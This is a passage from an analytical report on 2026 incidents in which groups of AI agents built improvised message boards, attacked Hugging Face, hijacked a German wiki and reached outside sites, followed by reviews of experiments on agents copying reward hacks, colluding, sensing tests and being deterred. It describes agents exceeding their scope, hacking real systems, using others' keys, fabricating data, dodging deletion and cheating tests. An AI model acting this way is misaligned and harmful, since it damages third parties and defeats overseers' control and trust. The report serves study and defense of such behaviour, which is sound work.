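That agent's reasoning suggests that it helped because it gave some weight to its peers and gave up very little by helping. An agent with an impossible task and days of budget left has few better uses for its time, so even a small w would be enough for it to help. Olson's theory also allows for members with so much at stake that they do the work whether or not others help, which could describe coordinators with unusually large budgets. Teams may also have provided a separate reward, since agents that worked together could get help from one another.

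However, the evidence against free-riding is only an impression. METR gives no count, and an agent that read other agents' results without contributing would leave few messages for an investigator to notice.

### Imitation or news on July 11

After the breakthrough on July 11, the share of agents on the message board that had taken part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

Threshold models can explain this rise. A fifth of the group had already joined, and the breakthrough brought in enough extra agents to push the others past their thresholds. But the joining condition can also explain it without imitation. Suppose that before the breakthrough an agent expected its contribution to raise each peer's chance by only d = 0.0001. With the earlier values of w and N, the left side is 0.005, and an agent with q = 0.02 stays out. If news of the breakthrough raises its estimate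 of d to 0.001, the left side becomes 0.05 and the agent joins, whatever the others do. Agents in the same position would all join when they read the same message.

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 why observing the group can't settle such a question. He called it the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which causes the other. A simple version of his argument uses the equation

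p = a + b × p, which gives p = a / (1 − b)

Here p is the share that joins, a is the share that would join if nobody else did, and b is the strength of imitation. Very different combinations of a and b produce the same rise in p from 20% to 90%.

| Strength of imitation (b) | Would join alone before the news (a) | Would join alone after the news (a) | Observed before | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
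| 0 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 18% | 20% | 90% |

Hiding the agents' participation from one another would have changed nothing in the top row, but in the bottom row it would have cut participation after the news from 90% to 18%.

Manski also warned that members of a group may behave alike because they are alike or face the same circumstances. Both apply here, since about 95% of the attackers were copies of one model and most agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. The attackers' recorded motives don't settle whether they influenced each other either, because an agent that wanted information about the scorer might have thought of Hugging Face only after seeing others go there.

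The timing weakly suggests imitation. In METR's data, participation climbs quickly from about 06:00, after a second agent had reproduced the breakthrough and posted its version on the board. Hundreds of agents made the attack their main project only around noon, about four hours before JAN183411 first ran its own command on a Hugging Face server. If agents had been reacting only to the first breakthrough, the largest shift should have come sooner. But agents read the board at irregular intervals, new batches were still arriving, and smaller discoveries in between could have persuaded some of them.

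Agents that arrived during the attack joined very quickly, but they found the news and the crowd in the same place, so either could have drawn them in. Shutting down the board would have removed both, so even a sharp fall in participation would not have shown which one had drawn the agents in.

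## Checking other incidents for the same pattern

The July attack alone can't show how often groups of agents behave this way, and METR's remit excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Several other incidents from 2026 help answer that question. For each, a reviewer needs to know how many agents took part, whether they communicated, whether they divided the work, and who checked the account of what happened.

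### OpenAI's earlier and later boards

Agents began leaving notes in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, two months before the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, dates the start to May 7, based on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. The earliest case in OpenAI's technical report is from May 8, when an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. The agent failed to get internet access through Artifactory but left a file there while trying. The request for a missing database file followed on May 12. A day later, other agents began finding such notes, and over time they added their own.

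By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. On June 26, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory, and one agent created a lasting account using access that another had obtained. Over the next eight days, agents shared commands, results and credentials on the board. This cooperation resembles how agents divided work in July, although OpenAI's account of these weeks doesn't mention coordinators or give the number of agents.

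OpenAI's staff saw signs of this well before the attack. One team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI's rebuild erased the board. Agents had a new one about a day after testing resumed. They didn't need the old messages to start again, though training may have taught them to look for such a channel.

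On July 19, agents in a later run found keys and code that the July group had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents were built on a different unreleased model, and OpenAI does not report that they wrote to one another. On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

These episodes do not independently confirm one another, because they took place on one company's systems and the last group relied on what earlier agents had left behind.

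### The German wiki

OpenAI agents with quite different tasks built a message board on the public web. In September 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site that anyone could edit. Import AI (2026) quotes their explanation that the agents' task involved looking things up online. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to web pages, but they found a way to write to them.

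*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents made test edits on another wiki on May 11 and began posting to DseWiki on May 24. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, then stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. Their tasks seem to have had time limits, so they left answers for one another.

A human administrator tried to remove the pages. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day at the peak, while agents created about 400. When agents noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ".

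The July agents also began their messages with "zz", but this isn't good evidence that one group learned from the other, because the prefix had a different practical use in each place. It delayed deletion on the wiki and put messages at the top of a list in Artifactory. An unusual habit shared by two groups is good evidence of copying only when they had little reason to arrive at it separately.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. One agent can use several names and several agents can share one, so the number of names is not a count of agents. The average is just under five messages per name, compared with more than 50 per agent on the July board. Short, timed tasks could explain the difference, but so could agents changing names often.

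The work looks more like a web-lookup task than the hacking test Ars Technica considers likely, since one of the backup pages concerned construction wages. If so, the wiki case shows that agents may build a shared channel even when their tasks have answers they can find. They also didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach the web. The evidence suggests that the agents pooled answers and shared warnings about deletions, rather than taking jobs from coordinators.

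The researchers think the wiki agents ran on a different model from the one behind the July attack, according to *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* in The Indian Express. Willison says training may have taught the model which wiki to use. If so, many agents could have reached the same site without any message directing them there, and only their later exchanges would count as communication.

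Outsiders had good but indirect evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to the company. Those names are weak evidence because anyone can choose them, but activity also stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The company then confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (*OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, The Business Times, 2026). Its statement gave no numbers, but the researchers published their data, so others can check the posts.

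### Traces on other websites

The wiki report set off a search for more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes about 30 edits to a school chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents worked on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that one group of volunteers had found at least 14 sites. Most of these finds are a few posts, and the volunteers haven't traced most of the sites to any company.

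In one case, Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher, found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stress that the figures were public and that the agents did not break into a private database, but using somebody else's key was probably still out of scope. Some of the agents' queries ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University, but it is unclear whether the agents meant others to read them.

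One volunteer gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. This is a good way to find more activity by the same group, but it would miss agents with other habits. Now that the phrases are public, a person could also plant them as a joke.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, according to its August 2026 *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer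 to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Such actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs (8.2%), but the rate varied widely by model. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs. One used GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models had no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

AISI found that one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As in July, the agents communicated through a shared environment, but AISI describes no replies, teams or division of work. It is unclear whether any of the agents ran at the same time, because AISI's heading refers to agents under test simultaneously but its text refers to "subsequent agents".

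AISI's 8.2% isn't comparable to the July participation rates of 58% and over 90%, because the denominators differ. AISI divided by all its runs, whether or not the agent ever saw a message from another agent, while the July rates are shares of the agents that had already found the board. The most comparable July figure is the share of all launched agents that joined the attack, which was at most 7%. It is close to 8.2% only by coincidence, because the numerators also differ. An agent that attacked some other outside system would count towards AISI's figure but not METR's.

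The runs also weren't independent. Some agents used what an earlier one had left, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the Wilson interval for 10 out of 122, which is 4.5% to 14.4% and assumes independent runs. A fairer comparison would include only the agents that found the GitHub messages and count how many acted on them.

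One similarity is that, in some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it can't yet say when they understood that their actions were real.

### Incidents without reported coordination

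Other companies' agents have also exceeded their scope. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Indian Express links agents from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to breaches since May. Neither account mentions agents working together, so these cases are evidence that agents from several developers will attack outside systems, but not that they will organise to do so.

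OpenAI has disclosed more cases of this kind. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes several of the six incidents the company published in September. In one, a model used an exposed key without permission to look up earnings figures for a California county, couldn't get them, and made some up. In another, an agent uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in its answer. Such an upload could become a channel between agents if others found it, but nothing in the account suggests that any did.

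| Incident (2026) | Agents | Communicated? | Divided work? | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's boards, May to early July | Not published | Yes | Some built on others' results | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | About 700 | Yes | Yes, with coordinators | OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face |
| Reuse of leftover keys at OpenAI, July 19 | Not published | Only through leftover material | None reported | OpenAI |
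| DseWiki, May to July | Unknown; 3,700 names | Yes | Pooled answers | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed its agents' role |
| Other websites, from May | Unknown | On some sites | Little evidence | Mostly unconfirmed |
| UK institute's tests, July | Agents in 10 of 122 runs | Yes, through GitHub | None reported | AISI; METR review planned |
| Testing at Anthropic and Meta | Not established | None reported | None reported | The companies |

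Agents found unapproved ways to communicate on several services and during different tasks, not only in the July attack, and the UK case involved an Anthropic model. Of these incidents, only the July attack had hundreds of participants, and only it had coordinators, who directed work against one outside company. Operators should therefore treat improvised communication as a known behaviour, but the evidence for large organised attacks still comes from one event.

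### Why the incidents don't give a frequency

The number of public reports depends on much more than how agents behave:

reports = runs × incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two companies each launch a million agents, and one agent in 10,000 causes an incident, so each company has 100 incidents. The first company detects 80% of its incidents and discloses half of those, which gives 40 reports. The second detects 10% and discloses them all, which gives 10. The first company's agents appear four times as dangerous, although both companies have the same incident rate.

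Detection varied greatly across the real cases. Outsiders could find the wiki posts because they were on a public site, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the notes in Artifactory. AISI noticed its incident through unusual data transfers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the July tests. OpenAI later searched its training records with monitors it had improved after studying the attack. It says that collaboration through side channels is rare in training, but such a search is best at finding behaviour that resembles the July case.

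Companies also choose what to disclose. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the industry had no clear reporting standard. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

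Legal reporting requirements do not fill the gap. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki, but would not say when it received it. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

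Changes in disclosure can also look like changes in behaviour. OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing them and now plans to report each one sooner, so its published count may rise even if its agents improve. At least three of its six September cases were discovered on the same day, May 25. A chart of incidents by discovery date would show a cluster on that day, which may reflect only when someone looked for them.

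Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, uses AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki episode to May 2023, three years too early. Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the same episode with the attack on Hugging Face, so a count of entries would include the wiki episode twice.

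The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Complete logs would show how many incidents are known. Calculating how often incidents occur would also require the number of runs, which OpenAI withheld for the July tests, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitoring missed.

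## Testing groups of agents in controlled experiments

An experimenter can give one group of agents a message board, withhold it from an otherwise identical group, and compare the results. Nobody could make this comparison for the July attack, because the board, the impossible tasks and the many similar agents were all present at once. Several research teams have run such experiments since August 2026. Their results leave little doubt that many agents copy a cheat when they see one. They provide much less evidence about whether a large group would organise an attack, because most of the experiments used short tasks in which cheating harmed nobody.

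### Recreating the message board

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreated the first step of the July incident, when agents that couldn't finish their tasks began asking other agents for help. Each run had 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, on a network with no internet access. Half of them were stuck because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake, as explained in a note in their workspace. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited messaging.

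Eleven of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for their key, the first about a minute into the run. In the comparison run, the same line of the file listed a read-only service instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

This result is relevant to how hundreds of agents ended up on one board in July. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents may converge because they receive the same task inputs or independently make the same discovery. In the replication, a shared input was enough to bring agents to the board, and no agent had to tell another where to find it.

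Asking for a missing key is hardly misconduct when no rule prohibits it, so Wang and colleagues also ran a version with a rule against messaging other workers. In that version, 39 of 50 stuck agents (78%) broke the rule by posting messages, compared with 31% who posted in the first version. The increase doesn't show that the rule encouraged messaging, because this version was also larger and included a sentence about scoring that the first one lacked.

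No agent answered the requests. Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, presumably because they already had what they needed. The replication therefore reproduces the requests for help but not the help that followed. It also doesn't reproduce the attack, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that an offline test can't recreate.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the sequence, but with only one live agent at a time. A program played the other agents by leaving notes in a simulated package store. The researchers ran up to nine models 64 times on each of four steps: leaving files in the store, asking for help, sharing a way around the restrictions, and using a shared method to reach an outside system. Attempts at out-of-scope hacking were very common in the last step, although some models' safeguards blocked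 the test.

Agents rarely asked for help, but they did so much more often when the researchers added one line telling them that they had been trained to collaborate effectively. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that collaboration training contributed to the July incident. However, such a line is a poor substitute for training, and an agent could read it as permission to contact others.

In Wang and colleagues' replication, stuck agents knew that another agent had their key, while in Slocum and colleagues' replication they had only hints that others were using similar files. Agents may be more willing to ask their peers when they have reason to expect an answer, but the two teams also used different models.

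Interest in other agents varied greatly, even between successive models from one developer. In the step that tested sharing, GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, reasoned about its peers 2% of the time, even when there were clear signs of them. GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared what it had found. Slocum and colleagues expect this interest to grow as developers train more models to work in teams. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a reassuring result for one version may not hold for the next.

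### Copying a peer's cheat

The largest set of experiments tested whether agents copy one another's cheating on programming problems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave each agent a problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

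When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. The difference seems to come from the instructions rather than from being in a team, because only the teams were told that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it. Comparing groups with lone agents can therefore be badly misleading unless both receive the same instructions.

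Seeing another agent's cheat had a large effect of its own. Vaid prepared versions of a record with different numbers of cheats that the system appeared to have accepted, and showed each version to 78 agents per model.

| Model | Cheated after seeing no cheats | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

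About 77% of the GPT-4.1 agents behaved as if they had a threshold of one in Granovetter's model, meaning that seeing one cheat was enough for them to cheat too. Only another 8% needed to see two or three. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

A cheat in the record gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the system tolerates cheating. Vaid found that agents copied a cheat far less often if the record didn't label it as accepted, which suggests that the sign matters. Yet most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected, so the method matters too. The example may not need to come from a peer. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate.

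The effect lasted as long as the agent remembered what it had seen. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also tested whether cheating could spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated more often (44%) than the rest (2%). This gap probably overstates the neighbours' influence, because Vaid assigned only the planted agent to cheat, and other neighbours may have cheated for the same reasons as the agent itself. On a second problem, no live agent cheated in any round, so whether cheating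 spread depended on the task.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a smaller average peer effect in a study of 420 teams. Each team had three live agents built on the same model and a fourth, scripted member. The live agents received different programming tasks, each with a faulty test, and were told to work alone and not discuss them. The scripted member either said that it had cheated and that everyone did so, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

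On average, 62.9% of agents cheated when their peer was silent, 66.2% after a message from the cheating peer, and 55.7% after a message from the honest peer. The models differed widely, as these results for four of the seven show.

| Model | Honest peer | Silent peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
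| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most models had little room to change their behavior, and some had chosen what to do before the peer sent a message. About 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the expected wrong answer into their code before they first ran the tests, and none read the peer's message. Ozer and colleagues conclude that a peer mainly influences models that are still deciding. Being in a team made almost no difference for DeepSeek, since 77.5% of its agents had cheated when they worked alone in an earlier study.

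The peer's justification also spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after reading the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Some called it "the team norm" based on that single message, whereas the July agent that wrote "peers doing it" had far more peers to cite.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either study, but Hu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying many hacks and GPT-5.5 almost none. Different model versions and tasks could explain the reversal.

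### Collusion with and without instructions

An experiment in which researchers tell agents to collude can measure whether the agents are able to, but not how often they would do it on their own.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in groups of agents that shared a task, such as allocating software jobs or scheduling meetings. Two agents in each group had a private channel. The researchers tested each model in two versions, one where they instructed the pair to maximise its own combined reward and one where the pair had only the group's common task. They compared both versions with groups that had a single public channel.

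They measured what agents did by calculating regret, the reward an agent misses by not making its best available choice:

regret = best reward available given the others' choices − reward received

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the pair

If the pair misses 0.1 on average and the others miss 0.3, the pair's advantage is 0.2. A separate language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

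| Instructions to the pair | Models in which the pair's advantage rose | Models in which the conversation score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common task only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If a private channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would about 1% of the time. Counting models ignores the size of each change, so a test that used the sizes could be more sensitive.

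A rise in the pair's advantage doesn't necessarily harm the group. In a pair that hadn't been told to collude, one agent sent a message claiming a job that suited its skills and suggesting that they avoid duplicates, which is what a principal would want. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to coordinate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra opportunity from the effect of secrecy.

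Agents' talk of colluding poorly predicted their actions. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often did not follow through. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the conversation score and the pair's advantage was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models.

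Harm also depended on the colluders' roles. In a simulated hospital system, colluding pairs usually achieved their aims if one member controlled the shared resources, while pairs from ordinary departments were less successful. A reviewer who finds a plan in the messages also needs to check whether the agents acted on it and whether they had the means to succeed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a clearer case of unprompted collusion. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Nobody told them to collude, but the profit goal gave them a reason to, which the agents in *Colosseum* lacked.

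The agents in the pricing game still matched one another's prices to the penny after Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. They could see the prices on a public listings board, which was itself a shared environment. Some of the matching could also have come from copies of the same model reasoning alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch exactly the same name. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the pricing game or give a comparison with agents that couldn't see one another's prices, so the result shows that collusion can happen but not how often.

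Agents that break rules sometimes work against one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. The agents sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out of accounts and disguised their own programs. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. The July agents had much less reason to fight, because information about the scorer could help all of them.

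### Why a group counts as one observation

Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 70 agents posted requests in one condition and none of 70 did in the other. They calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference about three times in 10,000. They treated all 140 agents as independent, but the agents could read one another's posts, so the first request may have prompted some of the others. If so, the data are closer to one observation per condition than to 70.

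Survey statisticians have a standard measure of how much information is lost when members of a group resemble one another. For a group of m agents, the variance of the group's average is

(s² / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here s² is the variance of one agent's outcome, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group. The second factor is called the design effect. If r = 0, the design effect is 1, and each agent counts as one observation. If r = 1, all the agents do the same thing, the design effect is m, and the whole group counts as one observation. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the group.

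| Correlation within the group (r) | Design effect for 1,200 agents | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.0 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 120.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 600.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 |

The roughly 1,200 agents on the July board may therefore carry about as much information as two independent agents. The correlation r of 0.5 is only an assumption, because nobody can estimate r from a single group. Making the group larger hardly helps, since the equivalent number of independent agents never exceeds 1/r. METR's count can still be accurate for that board, but it is a very uncertain guide to what another group would do.

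The correlation between agents' behavior is likely to be high in the cases that matter most. If participation has a tipping point, knowing what one agent did reveals what most of its peers did.

Dependence between teammates reduces the effective sample size less when teams are small. With three live agents per team and r = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so Ozer and colleagues' 1,260 agents would count as 630 independent ones. They allowed for the dependence by resampling whole teams when they calculated their margins of error. Vaid's 12 networks had 191 live agents each, or 2,292 in all. Even if r were only 0.1, the design effect would be 20, and those agents would count as about 115 independent ones. In many of Vaid's other experiments, agents saw a prepared record instead of live teammates, so their results are much closer to independent.

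The same reasoning applies to assigning conditions. Suppose half the agents in a group receive impossible tasks and half receive solvable ones. If the first half start an attack and the second half join it, comparing the halves will show little difference, even though the impossible tasks caused the attack. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every agent in a group the same condition and comparing whole groups.

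### A design that could separate the causes

No published experiment varies all the conditions that coincided in July. Such a study could test individual agents first and then live groups. The target would be a simulated company on a closed network, because agents in the UK institute's tests reached real people.

In the first stage, each run would have one live agent and a board of prepared messages, so the runs would be nearly independent. The researchers would vary four conditions.

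| Condition | Settings | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | None; read only; read and write | Does contact with peers raise participation, and does being able to reply matter? |
| Peers already taking part | 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% | How many others must join before an agent does? |
| Task | Solvable; impossible | Does the agent join because it can't pass honestly? |
| Peers' model | The agent's own; others | Do agents respond more to copies of themselves? |

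The baseline would be agents with no communication channel but the same instructions, permissions and budget as the others. Anthropic's comparison of groups and lone agents in a search for software vulnerabilities shows why these conditions need to match. A group of 45 cooperating agents found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities relative to the amount of text they processed.

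The experiment would also need messages that separate the effect of learning about a way into the target from the effect of seeing other agents take part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the July board made agents more capable, because they could use methods that others had shared. One version of the board could report that a way into the target existed without showing how many agents had joined. Another could show the number of participants but report no new way in. If the first version had the same effect as a board with both kinds of information, imitation would add little.

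The prepared messages should come from real runs, because in one of Vaid's earlier experiments 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that an agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. Agents must also learn of the messages before they decide to submit. In Ozer and colleagues' pilot, 36 agents learned of the peer's message only after they had decided, and none of them read it.

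The first stage would show what share of agents join at each level of participation. This is the function F in the threshold model, so the researchers could use it to predict the level at which participation in a live group would stop growing. The second stage would test that prediction. If participation in live groups went well beyond it, the number of participants alone couldn't explain the excess, and the researchers could look for the effects of persuasion or divided work.

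Suppose the second stage uses groups of 50 agents, with 0%, 10% or 50% of them scripted at the start. With two kinds of task and two kinds of peer, this gives 12 conditions. About 20 groups per condition would usually be enough to detect a large difference, such as an attack that takes over 10% of groups in one condition and 50% in another. That would take 240 groups and 12,000 agents, fewer than the 20,111 that Vaid counted across 17 experiments. Detecting smaller differences would take many more groups, and adding agents to each group would be a poor substitute for adding groups.

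Groups that mix different models need particular care, because replacing copies of one model with other models also changes how readily the peers join in the cheating. Ozer and colleagues ran 60 teams that combined models from three companies. The cheating rate was 60.0% with a silent peer and 71.7% with a cheating one, but they drew the companies at random, so the mix varied from team to team. A better comparison would keep the mix fixed and follow agents of one model in both mixed groups and groups of copies. Yang and colleagues give similar advice more generally, because changing how agents are connected often also changes their shared memory and permissions.

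Short runs would be cheap. The model fees for Ozer and colleagues' 420 teams came to $51. But their agents had at most 20 turns each, while some July agents worked for days, long enough for coordinators to emerge and recruit others. At least some of the second-stage groups would have to run for days too, and those runs would account for most of the cost.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents often recognise that they are in an experiment, and this can bias the results in either direction. Slocum and colleagues found that many agents wrote that their task might be artificial. The agents most often thought the researchers were testing whether they would make up data when a task was impossible. In 64 runs of one task, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about fabrication in 47 but about hacking in only two, and it hacked anyway both times. An agent may therefore take more care over the behaviour it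 thinks is being tested than over other behaviour.

Some agents thought they were being tested on ability, which could encourage them to try forbidden methods. A few suspected they were being tested on whether they would behave well, which would probably discourage them. In the experiment on asking for help, agents broke into the researchers' test system, read how it scored them, and concluded that they would score better by posting a request, which was the misconduct the researchers were trying to measure.

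Slocum and colleagues excluded the runs in which agents had read the test system's code. That was sensible, but excluding every suspicious agent could create a new bias. A board full of cheating peers may look staged, so more agents would be excluded from that condition, and the rest would no longer be comparable with agents in the other conditions. It would be safer to keep all the runs in the main analysis and vary suspicion deliberately, for example by telling half the groups that they are in a test. Here, too, every agent in a group should be told the same thing, because suspicion can spread. GLM 5.3 occasionally posted warnings to other agents that their surroundings seemed simulated.

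An agent can also know it is being tested without believing that everything in the test is fake. In July, agents recognised the benchmark they were working on and attacked a real company anyway. Researchers should therefore record separately whether an agent thinks it is being tested and whether it thinks the target is real. The agents' written reasoning will only partly show this. The most informative cases would be those in which an agent wrote that the target was real before deciding whether to join.

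## Deterring agents from joining

Instructions, objections from peers, reporting routes and penalties can keep an agent out of an attack only if they change its decision about whether to join. Most of the theory behind these measures comes from the economics of crime, and most of the experiments use simulated markets and simple games. AI agents that use tools differ from criminals and simulated firms in ways that affect nearly every result.

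### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time. If an offence brings a gain of Y, the penalty is f and the chance of conviction is p, its expected value is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is how much the person values an outcome. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p × f. A penalty then deters the offence when

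p × f > Y

For example, a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters only offences worth less than $100.

The same condition applies to an agent that is thinking of cheating on its task. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 to the agent and a failure is worth 0, and that it has a chance q of passing honestly. If a cheat always passes unless the scorer detects it, cheating gains the agent 1 − q. Detection costs it the pass, plus any further deduction S, so the penalty deters when

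p × (1 + S) > 1 − q

An agent with an impossible task has q = 0. If the only penalty for a detected cheat is a failing score, S is also 0, and the condition can't hold at any detection rate. Disqualification doesn't deter this agent, because the agent would fail anyway. Yet disqualification was the only penalty threatened in the ExploitGym instructions.

An operator can change this by deducting points for a detected cheat, or by giving some credit to an agent that stops and reports that it can't solve the task. The table shows the deduction needed to deter an agent with an impossible task.

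| Chance of detection | Deduction needed if an honest report earns nothing | Deduction needed if an honest report earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 | More than 6 |
| 50% | More than 1 | More than 0.4 |
| 90% | More than 0.11 | None |

The 0.3 credit for stopping would make the test understate what the model can do, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving its task would do better to stop.

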